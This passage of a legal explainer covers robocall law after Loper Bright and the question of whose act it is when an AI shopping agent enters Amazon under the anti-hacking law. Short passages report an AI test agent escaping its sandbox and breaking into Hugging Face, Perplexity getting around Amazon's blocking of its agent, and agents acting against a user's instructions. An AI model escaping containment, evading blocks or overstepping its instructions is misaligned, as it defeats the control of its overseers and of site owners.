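Congress expressly allowed the FCC to exempt some calls from the robocall law, the TCPA. But much of the FCC's other work on the TCPA, including its 2024 ruling that AI voices are "artificial", depends on how it reads words that Congress left undefined. For forty years, courts generally had to accept a regulator's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Since Loper Bright ended that requirement about two years ago, judges have rejected the FCC's views on how a person consents to a robocall and on whether a text message is a call.

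### Chevron and its replacement

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about whether a "stationary source" of pollution in the Clean Air Act meant one smokestack or a whole factory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen the whole factory, and the Supreme Court upheld that reading under a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, that answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the regulator's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

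The theory was that when Congress left part of a statute unclear, it wanted the regulator administering that statute to settle the meaning. This made old statutes flexible, because a regulator could change its reading as technology or the administration changed. Under a 2005 decision about cable internet, a regulator could even adopt a reading that contradicted an earlier court ruling, as long as the statute was ambiguous.

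The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. The federal fisheries regulator wanted observers on half of certain herring boats' trips, and it made the owners pay if government money ran out. An observer could cost $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by up to a fifth. The fisheries statute specified who pays for observers in three other situations, but it didn't mention Atlantic herring. The lower courts deferred to the regulator and upheld its rule.

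The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and sent the herring dispute back to the lower courts. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts reviewing a regulator's action to decide "all relevant questions of law". He thought many ambiguities are accidental and therefore poor evidence that Congress wanted a regulator to resolve them. He also thought every statute has a best reading and that no other reading is permissible. Justice Kagan dissented, objecting that the decision put judges in the "commanding role" on regulation (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

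A regulator's reading of a statute can still persuade a judge, but a judge who disagrees after considering it must follow her own. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which predates *Chevron* and is still good law, courts give the regulator's reading weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time it is. Judges have traditionally given the most respect to a reading that the regulator adopted around the time the statute passed and has kept since. They may also learn from a reading that depends on facts the regulator knows well, such as how phone networks carry calls.

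Congress can also give a regulator discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. A court then checks that the regulator stayed within the limits Congress set and gave sensible reasons. Congress gave the FCC this kind of discretion to exempt calls, so *Loper Bright* barely affects that power. It is much less clear whether the FCC's general power to write rules that "implement" the TCPA includes the same discretion.

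If a court upheld a regulator's action under *Chevron*, the ruling still stands as precedent, and its reliance on *Chevron* isn't enough reason to overturn it. A court may therefore interpret one phrase in a statute afresh while the phrase next to it keeps a meaning that a regulator chose twenty years ago.

A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, requires a regulator that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it, even when a statute's words seem to grant that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to stop the EPA from using a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine probably doesn't threaten the AI-voice ruling, which applied an existing ban to one more kind of voice. But it would be a serious obstacle if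 a regulator tried to license every AI agent in the country under a statute from the last century.

### Private suits after McLaughlin

*Loper Bright* didn't settle whether a court must follow an agency's interpretation in a lawsuit between private parties. Most TCPA cases are lawsuits of this kind, and the Hobbs Act seemed to make the FCC's interpretation binding in them. The Act gives anyone who thinks an FCC order is invalid 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Some courts concluded that after that, a trial judge had to follow the order even if it was wrong.

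*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) began with junk faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. McLaughlin sued on behalf of everyone who had received certain fax advertisements, including those who got them through online services that work much like email. During the case, the FCC declared that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The trial judge thought he had to follow this ruling, so he threw out the online claims and broke up the class. That left claims over twelve paper faxes, worth $6,000 at $500 each.

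In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a trial court must interpret the statute for itself and give the FCC's view only "appropriate respect". An analysis published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally favors business defendants, describes the decision as an "opportunity" for companies facing TCPA suits. But it also acknowledges that plaintiffs can now challenge FCC readings, and the defendant in *McLaughlin* had relied on the FCC's reading.

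The decision matters to the makers of AI agents because many of these companies didn't exist when the FCC issued the rules they have to follow. A company founded in 2025 could not have challenged the FCC's February 2024 ruling on AI voices within the 60-day limit. If someone sues the company over a call, it can now argue that the FCC got the statute wrong.

### Consent by checkbox and by word of mouth

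People who fill in a form on a website that compares car loans often tick a box agreeing to calls from the site's partners. The site then sells each person's details to the partners as a "lead". In one case, the FCC found that a company making student loan robocalls had relied on consent forms about unrelated subjects, with more than 5,000 possible callers listed on a separate page.

In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule to stop this. A person could agree to robocalls from only one seller at a time, and the calls had to be "logically and topically" related to what she was doing when she agreed. According to the National Consumer Law Center's article *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments in 2024/2025*, about a third of the roughly 4.5 billion robocalls Americans get each month are telemarketing, and consumer groups, 26 state attorneys general and the telecom industry all expected the rule to eliminate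 many unwanted calls.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck the rule down three days before it was due to take effect, in a direct challenge by a group representing insurance marketers. The statute requires "prior express consent" without defining it, so Judge Branch (2025), in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC*, used the common law meaning, under which a person consents by stating clearly and unmistakably, before the call, that she is willing to receive it. Under that definition, she can consent to calls from two banks at once, or to calls about home repairs while shopping for a mortgage. The FCC's lawyer admitted at argument that the statute would allow the home repair calls without the new rule.

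The FCC relied on its power to "implement" the statute. Branch used a 1989 dictionary to define the word as carrying something into effect, and held that the FCC had instead tried to alter what Congress wrote by requiring more than "prior express consent." Branch also refused to uphold the rule on the ground that it was good policy, which it may well have been, because that was an argument for Congress.

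Cheap AI callers make bought leads more valuable. Suppose the water filter company buys 10,000 names from a home improvement website where each person ticked one box agreeing to artificial-voice calls from several named firms. Under the 2023 rule, ticking that box would not have counted as valid consent. Without the rule, it may be enough, and the company may avoid the $5 million liability. A box that refers to thousands of partners listed on a hidden page is a weaker defense, because a judge could still find that nobody clearly agreed to anything.

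A court next rejected an older FCC rule. Since 2012 the agency has required written consent for telemarketing robocalls but only oral consent for others, such as fraud alerts. Radley Bradford had given his cellphone number to a Texas pest control company when he signed up for its service. The company sent him prerecorded calls about scheduling "renewal inspections", and he booked the inspections and renewed his plan four times. He then sued, arguing that these were sales calls and that he had never agreed to them in writing.

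The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against him in February 2026. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) consulted the 1990 edition of Black's Law Dictionary, which defined express consent as consent given "either viva voce [by word of mouth] or in writing". Oral consent was therefore enough for any robocall, whether or not it was a sales call, so the court didn't need to decide which kind these were.

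The court's dictionary argument is convincing, but its finding that Bradford had in fact consented is weaker. The same definition describes express consent as "requiring no inference or implication", yet it takes at least a small inference to conclude that someone who gives a phone number on a pest control form has agreed to recorded calls about renewals. Bradford raised this too late, in his reply brief, but the court answered him anyway, noting that he had told the company it could call him on his cellphone and had never asked it to stop.

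The two decisions differ in reach. The Eleventh Circuit was reviewing the FCC's order itself, so its decision ended the one-to-one rule nationwide. The Fifth Circuit was deciding a private suit and did not strike down the written-consent rule, which still applies where courts haven't rejected it, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* explains. A federal trial court in Maryland followed the Fifth Circuit within a month, according to Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. Bond and Ricci (2026), in *TCPA Reset*, warn that state laws may still require written consent.

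*Bradford* makes it easier for an AI agent that answers the phone to get consent for a sales call. If a woman in Houston calls the water filter company, the agent can ask whether it may call her back with an offer, and her spoken "yes" is probably all the consent federal law requires. In most other states, the company should still get consent in writing.

### Whether a text is a telephone call

The TCPA's do-not-call provisions let a person sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" in a year from a company that breaks the rules. Congress could not have meant text messages when it passed the law in 1991, because the first one was sent in 1992. The FCC later decided that texts count as calls, and for years courts mostly accepted that reading.

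That agreement ended quickly after *McLaughlin*. On July 21, 2025, a month after the decision, a federal judge in Illinois held that texts aren't calls under these provisions, and a federal judge in Oregon held that they are. By July 2026, at least ten district court decisions had held within a year that texts aren't calls, and at least twice as many had held that they are, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented texts to DNC numbers* (2026).

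The Illinois case became *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. Blackstone, which sells home sleep tests, kept sending marketing texts to people who had replied "STOP" or joined the national do-not-call list. On July 14, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the recipients couldn't sue under this provision. They had also received some voice calls but never argued that those calls were enough on their own (National Law Review, *TEXTS ARE NOT CALLS*, 2026).

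Judge Kirsch's opinion began with dictionaries from around 1991, which defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, and "to call" as to get, or try to get, into communication by telephone. Under those definitions, a telephone call was communication by sound, so a text message did not qualify because it does not reproduce sound at a distance.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition of "call" doesn't mention sound. The sound comes in through "telephone", and a phone that receives texts is still a telephone. In *Alvarez v. Fiesta Nissan*, a federal judge in Texas also consulted dictionaries from the period and concluded that "telephone calls" include texts (Backman and Taub, 2026, *Another Court Concludes that Text Messages Count as "Telephone Calls"*). The judge also gave weight to the statute's protective purpose and to ordinary usage.

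Kirsch had a better argument from the rest of the statute. Nearby provisions regulate "telephone solicitation", which Congress defined as starting a telephone "call or message", but the provision on private suits mentions only calls. If a message were just a type of call, Congress wouldn't have needed both words. Congress also knew in 1991 that people could send writing over phone lines, because it regulated faxes in the same act and called them messages. One could reply that in 1991 a telephone "message" probably brought to mind a recorded sales pitch, which is certainly a call. But anyone who thinks the provision on private suits covers texts still has to explain why Congress left out "message" there.

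The court rejected the plaintiffs' several other arguments. The court owed the FCC respect, but the FCC had extended the do-not-call list to texts under a provision that uses the broader term. Congress had left the FCC's position alone for years, but it had amended other parts of the same section to mention text messages and never changed this one. The plaintiffs also warned that the law would become steadily less useful as technology changed. According to *Should Text Messages be Considered "Calls" Under the TCPA?* (Sandy, 2026), the court replied that the "march of technology" was no reason to depart from the text. The court also noted that Congress had worried in 1991 about sales calls tying up lines needed in emergencies, which texts don't do.

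The Ninth Circuit had said in *Howard* six months earlier that texts are calls, but it was interpreting the separate ban on robocalls, so the two courts disagree about the word without having ruled on the same provision. K&L Gates' *Seventh Circuit Rules That Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* (2026) noted that the question was also before the Eleventh Circuit in *Radvansky v. Kendo Holdings* as of August 2026. Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts* reported that Zillow was still asking a court in October to dismiss a new suit, arguing that its texts weren't calls.

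The number of trial courts on each side is a poor guide to what judges think the words mean. Most of those siding with consumers have relied on earlier appeals court decisions, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that advises defendants to challenge those decisions. In one of them, from 2009, the court accepted the FCC's view of text messages because *Chevron* required it to. Several trial judges in the Ninth Circuit have said they would rule the other way if they were free to. Justice Gorsuch argued in *Loper Bright* that old *Chevron* cases should bind only the parties to them, but the majority didn't adopt that view. The Seventh Circuit's ruling also overrode several Illinois decisions that had favored consumers.

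For the water filter company, a texting agent now carries less legal risk in three states, because people there can't sue over its texts under the do-not-call provision. The FCC can still act, and state law may also apply. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not 'Telephone Calls' Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) points out that Indiana and Wisconsin restrict sales texts to numbers on their own do-not-call lists. Both legislatures wrote "text message" into their statutes, so judges don't need to consult a 1991 dictionary to decide whether those laws cover texts.

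### The AI-voice ruling without deference

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices should hold up much better in court than its views on consent and texts. A judge interpreting "artificial or prerecorded voice" would ask what those words meant in 1991, and might reach the same conclusion without relying on the FCC.

A computer-generated voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial", which in 1991, as now, described something people had made, usually to imitate something natural. A defendant could start by arguing that a computer has no "voice", because in its most basic sense a voice is sound that a person makes with the throat and mouth. But Congress wrote "artificial" before "voice", and an artificial thing need not be the natural thing it imitates, just as artificial flowers aren't flowers in the botanical sense.

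An AI voice is still an "artificial voice" when listeners can't tell it from a human one, just as an artificial diamond is still artificial when a jeweler can't tell it from a natural one. The defendant might next argue that the term meant the flat, robotic speech that machines produced in 1991, but that speech was only an example of what the term covered. Even the *Steidinger* court accepted that a term with a fixed meaning can cover later technology, as Kirkland & Ellis (2026) notes. The court excluded text messages because they lack sound, which it thought a telephone call had to have, whereas an AI voice has everything an artificial voice needed in 1991.

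The surrounding words also support applying the ban to AI calls. Congress banned an artificial "or" prerecorded voice, so "artificial" presumably covers more than recordings. The ban on calls to cellphones also makes no exception for machines that can hold a conversation. A company that wants such an exception is asking the court to add words to the statute, and the Fifth Circuit refused to let the FCC do that with "written". An AI call occupies the line just as a recorded one does, so the point about emergencies that hurt the plaintiffs in *Steidinger* would help plaintiffs suing over AI calls.

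If the court did look to the FCC under *Skidmore*, the FCC's reading would deserve moderate weight. The reading is well reasoned and consistent with the FCC's 2020 decision on soundboards, but it came 33 years after the statute and doesn't depend much on technical expertise.

The FCC matters more on other questions about AI callers:

| Question | Does the 1991 text answer it? | What depends on the FCC |
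|---|---|---|
| Is a cloned or invented AI voice covered? | Yes, as "artificial" | Very little |
| Is software that plays recorded clips covered? | Yes, as "prerecorded" | Very little |
| Is a live speaker covered if software changes her accent? | Not clearly | A good explanation could tip a close case |
| Must consent to a sales call be in writing? | No, according to the Fifth Circuit | The whole requirement |
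| Must the caller reveal that the voice is AI? | No | A new rule, which the FCC has proposed |
| Can some AI calls go ahead without consent? | Yes, if the FCC exempts them | The exemption, within limits set by Congress |

The hardest case is a live speaker who uses accent software. The FCC treated AI voices as artificial mainly because no person is speaking. Here a person is speaking, but a computer makes the sound the listener hears. A judge could rule either way, and a careful FCC opinion might decide the outcome.

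The FCC's 2024 disclosure proposals would also get a mixed reception in court. In the Eleventh Circuit, requiring notice about AI in requests for consent would look a lot like adding to the "prior express consent" that the TCPA requires. The notice during the call has better support, because a separate part of the TCPA orders the FCC to set standards for systems that transmit artificial-voice messages. Those standards must require the messages to identify the caller. It is uncertain whether they can also require the messages to identify the caller as software, but the FCC could at least cite a specific grant of power.

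### Regulators blocked, or judges in their place

*Loper Bright* can be read as stopping regulators from keeping old laws up to date. The FCC wrote a rule to stop lead sellers from turning one click into thousands of calls, and lost in court. The Fifth Circuit rejected the agency's older written-consent rule after it had been in force for over a decade. Even a win may not last. A Sixth Circuit panel upheld the FCC's expanded rules on reporting data breaches, but the full court then decided to rehear the case, as Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told* reported. A regulator considering a rule for AI agents has to expect years of litigation, and after *McLaughlin* a company can contest the regulator's reading of the statute long after the rule takes effect.

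On the other view, judges can still update old laws. Under *Loper Bright*, they must find the best reading of a statute, which is sometimes a broad one. The Texas judge in *Alvarez* owed the FCC no deference but still sided with the consumer. The Ninth Circuit described AI-generated voices as artificial before the FCC ruled on them.

Consumers can also use the new freedom against the FCC. In October 2026 it adopted an order letting a company choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way. The order took effect on November 25, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). Suppose a man tells an AI agent on the phone to stop calling him. The agent understands the request, but the company accepts withdrawals only through its website, so the calls continue. He could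 sue and argue that consent means willingness, that he was no longer willing, and that the FCC can't change this any more than it could require one-to-one consent. He might lose, but before *McLaughlin* many trial judges would have refused to consider the argument.

The second reading seems more accurate for broad words like "artificial", which judges can apply to new machines on their own. The first is more accurate when a statute uses a narrow term, or when protecting people from a new practice requires a duty the statute doesn't mention. *Chevron* sometimes let a regulator fill such gaps, but a judge who follows the 1991 meaning mostly can't.

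Judges are also slower and less consistent than agencies. An FCC rule used to mean the same thing in Chicago and Los Angeles. Now a company texting people in both cities has to track conflicting rulings, often without knowing where each recipient lives. Roberts doubted that *Chevron* had produced much uniformity, and saw no reason to prefer uniformity to a correct reading. But conflicting rulings still make compliance harder for a business whose AI agent contacts people in fifty states, and they can make a person's right to sue depend on which side of the Illinois border she lives on.

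The Supreme Court may eventually settle whether a text is a call. Congress could settle it sooner by adding "or text message" to the provision on private suits, or by telling the FCC to define "telephone call", which would give the agency the kind of discretion that *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect. A bill to amend the TCPA returned to Congress in 2026, but Squire Patton Boggs notes that the bill does not address whether a text is a call.

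## Whose act it is when an AI agent acts

In the robocall cases, judges disagreed about what counts as a voice, a call or consent, but they rarely had to decide who made the call. With other AI agents, deciding who acted can be the hardest part. Suppose a customer switches on a shopping agent, the agent's maker tells it where to click, and it fills a basket in an online store whose owner has banned the agent. A court could attribute the act to the customer, the maker or both, and the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on which it chooses.

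*Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on whether the customer using an AI agent or Perplexity, which built it, was the one entering Amazon's computers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA, the 1986 law against unauthorized access to computers, to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court decided that it was the customer, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law.

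### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, much as Chrome does, and comes with an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a man who has logged in to Amazon tells the Assistant to find him a desk lamp. His browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular lamp. His browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

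Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several allies gave the clearest account of this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court found this account matched both companies' descriptions of the system.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's launch that it didn't want the company's agents in its store. It also objected to Perplexity disguising them. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have shown an agent was at work and let Amazon block it. Amazon found another way to detect and block the Assistant for a while, but Perplexity got around that. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, a commentary that welcomes the ruling, points out that ordinary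 browsers and privacy tools leave out identifying strings every day.

In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law.

### An injunction that never took effect

To win a civil case under this part of the CFAA, a company has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and obtained information. It also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Most earlier cases were about authorization, and three of them are relevant here.

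In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together in one place, and Facebook users gave it their passwords. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable because, once Facebook had objected, it needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the CFAA. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he had permission to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter under the CFAA. The Court warned that a broader reading would make criminals of people who break everyday computer rules.

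In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting data from public web pages isn't access "without authorization." But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

The trial judge in Amazon's case, Maxine Chesney, followed *Power Ventures*. In a short order on March 9, 2026, she found that the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and barred Perplexity from sending it into those accounts. On March 17, the day the order was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

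At the hearing in June, the appeals judges sounded unsure. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in, and said much of the case depended "on the proper analogy". According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker called the 1986 law "not really built" for AI. He also asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

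### "Whoever" and "access"

Judge Milan Smith's opinion of August 4 threw out the injunction. Most of its reasoning concerns two words in the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person and reasoned that the Assistant, "however advanced" it may be, is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.

Judges deciding whether a text message is a "call" consulted dictionaries from around 1991. Smith instead cited the Cambridge English Dictionary's website as of July 2026. That did no harm, since nobody thinks the meaning of "whoever" has changed since 1986.

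But "whoever" also includes corporations such as Perplexity. A company that sent a robot into a rival's warehouse at night could hardly defend itself by arguing that robots aren't people. So the court still had to ask whether Perplexity had used its tool to access Amazon's computers.

The court relied on *Van Buren*, which defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity received pictures of the user's screen and sent back instructions. In the court's view, neither amounted to entering Amazon's servers, which the user entered with the Assistant's help.

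This is the most debatable part of the opinion. The court saw Perplexity as roughly like a man who hasn't entered a bank vault but telephones a friend inside and tells him which drawer to open. But the friend can think for himself, while Perplexity's servers control where the browser clicks. Perplexity seems closer to the pilot of a drone that flies in through a window, and many people would say that the pilot had intruded. The best reply is that the browser belongs to the user, who started it, chose the store and asked for the lamp.

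Earlier cases didn't settle the point. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that the defendant accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but the Ninth Circuit thought the relevant fact was the same in both cases: the company's own servers did not connect to the platform's.

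The court also invoked the rule of lenity, under which doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute favors the defendant. Amazon's suit was civil, but the same words define the crime, so they must have the same meaning in both kinds of case. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was illegally accessing Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping, and they doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with a new kind of browser.

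The reasoning resembles Justice Holmes's in the 1931 stolen-airplane case. It also makes the CFAA harder to extend to AI agents than a purely civil statute with equally broad wording, because courts interpret ambiguities in the CFAA in the defendant's favor even in civil suits.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although this part of the opinion is weaker. The California law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and it covers anyone who commits or causes unauthorized access. Perplexity's instructions do seem to cause the clicks. The court said that the user was still the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

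The court limited its holding. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left *Power Ventures* in place and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant. It also left open the possibility that "on a different record or new facts" Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry.

Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case so that the ruling wouldn't "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. It complained that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent is responsible for it and that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs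 rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On September 10 the court denied the request, leaving the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case continues in the trial court, where Amazon can try to build the "different record".

### Moving the agent to the developer's servers

Many agents don't work like Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, has used its own virtual computer since 2025, so when it shops, the requests come from the developer's machine.

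The Ninth Circuit's main reason for clearing Perplexity wouldn't apply there. The developer's computer would be communicating with Amazon's, so a court could easily find that the developer accessed Amazon's computers and then consider whether that access was authorized. *Power Ventures* is still the law on authorization in the Ninth Circuit, and it favors Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and Ropes & Gray both warn developers that such designs carry more risk.

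It would be odd for the outcome to depend on which machine sends the requests. In both cases the customer gives the same order and gets the same lamp, and the developer's servers decide where to click. Most customers couldn't say which machine it is. Still, the CFAA is a law about entering computers, and whether someone broke a law about entry often depends on where they were.

Two writers focus instead on whom the agent is working for. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued since 2016 that a person who uses someone else's password has authorization if and only if he is acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, compares this to giving an employee a house key to feed the pets, which doesn't entitle him to hold a party there. Under this test, a developer could access Amazon and still be innocent because it would be relying on the customer's permission.

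Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, turns the idea into a rule. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the same permission to access a platform as the user, whichever computer the agent runs on. The platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. If the agent bought the lamp and also copied the customer's order history into a database the developer planned to sell, the developer would be responsible for the copying.

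This seems a better rule than one about the location of a server, but it takes a side on the main disagreement between the companies. Amazon thinks a store may refuse to serve robots. A physical shop can usually turn away a customer's personal shopper, and trespass law will support the refusal. Wu replies that Amazon is objecting to the customer's choice of tool, and that such restrictions carry little weight under the CFAA after *Van Buren*. But the Court in *Van Buren* expressly left open whether limits written into contracts and policies can count as closed gates. Wu also points out that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", shops on other retailers' sites. If every platform could veto an agent merely by objecting, those retailers could block Amazon's agent too.

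### Leaving the agent alone overnight

Suppose a user tells an agent built like Comet to buy a certain lamp on Amazon if the price falls below $40, and it buys the lamp while she is asleep. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs directions from the user as well as from Perplexity. The user's standing order is still a direction. She chose the store and the task, and her own computer sent the requests, so she is probably still the one who accessed Amazon.

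If she had asked for the cheapest lamp anywhere, the agent might have used her saved passwords to log in to six stores, including one that bans agents. Under the court's reasoning, she still seems to be the person who logged in to that store. It is harder to say that she did so intentionally, as the CFAA requires, since she was asleep and may have forgotten she had an account there. Ropes & Gray thinks the analysis may change as agents act with more autonomy and less direction.

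### When the agent disobeys

The "user did it" answer is harder to defend when the agent disobeys the user. If a user tells the agent to stay off Amazon and it goes there anyway, the agent can't violate the CFAA, because it isn't a person. Under the court's reasoning, Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's servers. The user arguably did, but against her own wishes, so it is quite possible that nobody has broken the law.

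That hardly matters when the only result is an unwanted lamp, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had guessed a stranger's password. Wu's test doesn't fully solve this, because it depends on whether the agent was serving the user or the developer, and a malfunctioning agent may be serving neither. When an employee acts for his own purposes, the law can at least hold him responsible.

Something like this happened in July 2026, except that no user was involved. According to Techdirt, an agent that OpenAI was testing found an unknown software flaw, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had done something similar. Those models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

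The Perplexity ruling doesn't protect either company here, since there was no customer to treat as the person entering. The word "intentionally" in the CFAA may protect them. People who asked why nobody was facing charges often brought up Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988. He was convicted under the CFAA even though he hadn't meant to do damage. But he meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court thought that was enough. The AI companies apparently meant their agents to stay inside the test.

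### What the ruling leaves users facing

The court's ruling cleared Perplexity and made Perplexity's customers the people who access Amazon. Techdirt supports the ruling but warns that a platform that wants to get rid of agents could now go after their users. The panel had doubts about prosecuting shoppers, but a lawyer could still send them demand letters, which can work without a lawsuit. Techdirt points out that the record industry spent years suing its own customers.

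A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper looks weak, though. She has an account and a valid password, so she is authorized to access the site, and *Van Buren* suggests that using a forbidden tool doesn't change that. Amazon would also need to show a $5,000 loss, which would be hard to attribute to one shopper's purchases.

Contract law is a more realistic danger. In a footnote, the court said its decision doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. According to Wu, those terms already allow Amazon to close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, but nothing in the record suggests it has closed any over the Assistant. Presumably it would rather fight Perplexity than lose customers. The *hiQ* judgment shows that a contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails, but hiQ was a company that had broken a user agreement on a large scale.

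Developers have reason to worry too. In a comment beneath McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that a developer who does too much for its users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one legally acting. His example is a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster wouldn't block them. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, perhaps only the brokers should have been liable, or perhaps the relaying put RMG over the line. A developer can't tell which from the opinion, and finding out in court is expensive.

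McCarthy is more positive about the Ninth Circuit's decision, which he thinks replaced a bad precedent with a better one. He had called the trial judge's order "a shockingly poor effort".

### A chatbot and a hiring program

Deciding whose act it was is much easier when a business uses an AI agent on its own website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow refunds after the trip.

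The tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but they would probably reach the same result, because Air Canada chose the chatbot, profited from it and was the only party that could correct it. The water filter company is in much the same position over the invented discount.

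The Canadian decision in *Moffatt* doesn't help with Amazon's complaint, because Amazon's dispute involved three parties and Amazon hadn't chosen to deal with the agent. *Moffatt* would be more useful to a Comet user who sued Perplexity after the Assistant gave him false information.

American employment law offers another answer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and said they all turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't his employer.

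Federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include the employer's agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to go ahead on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley, a job applicant, alleged that employers had given Workday work once done by human recruiters, and that its software did more than apply their criteria mechanically. The judge worried that treating decisions by software differently from decisions by people could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025, she let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

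The legal agent in that theory is Workday the company, so the case fits the usual view that software can't be a legal agent. But the Ninth Circuit cleared the software maker in *Perplexity* because a user was directing the tool, while the judge in *Mobley* let a claim proceed against a software maker partly because the tool was making the decisions. The statutes explain much of the difference. Congress expressly extended the discrimination laws to an employer's agents, while the CFAA applies only to whoever accessed the computer. A court can therefore give different answers about the same software, depending on the claim.

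### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

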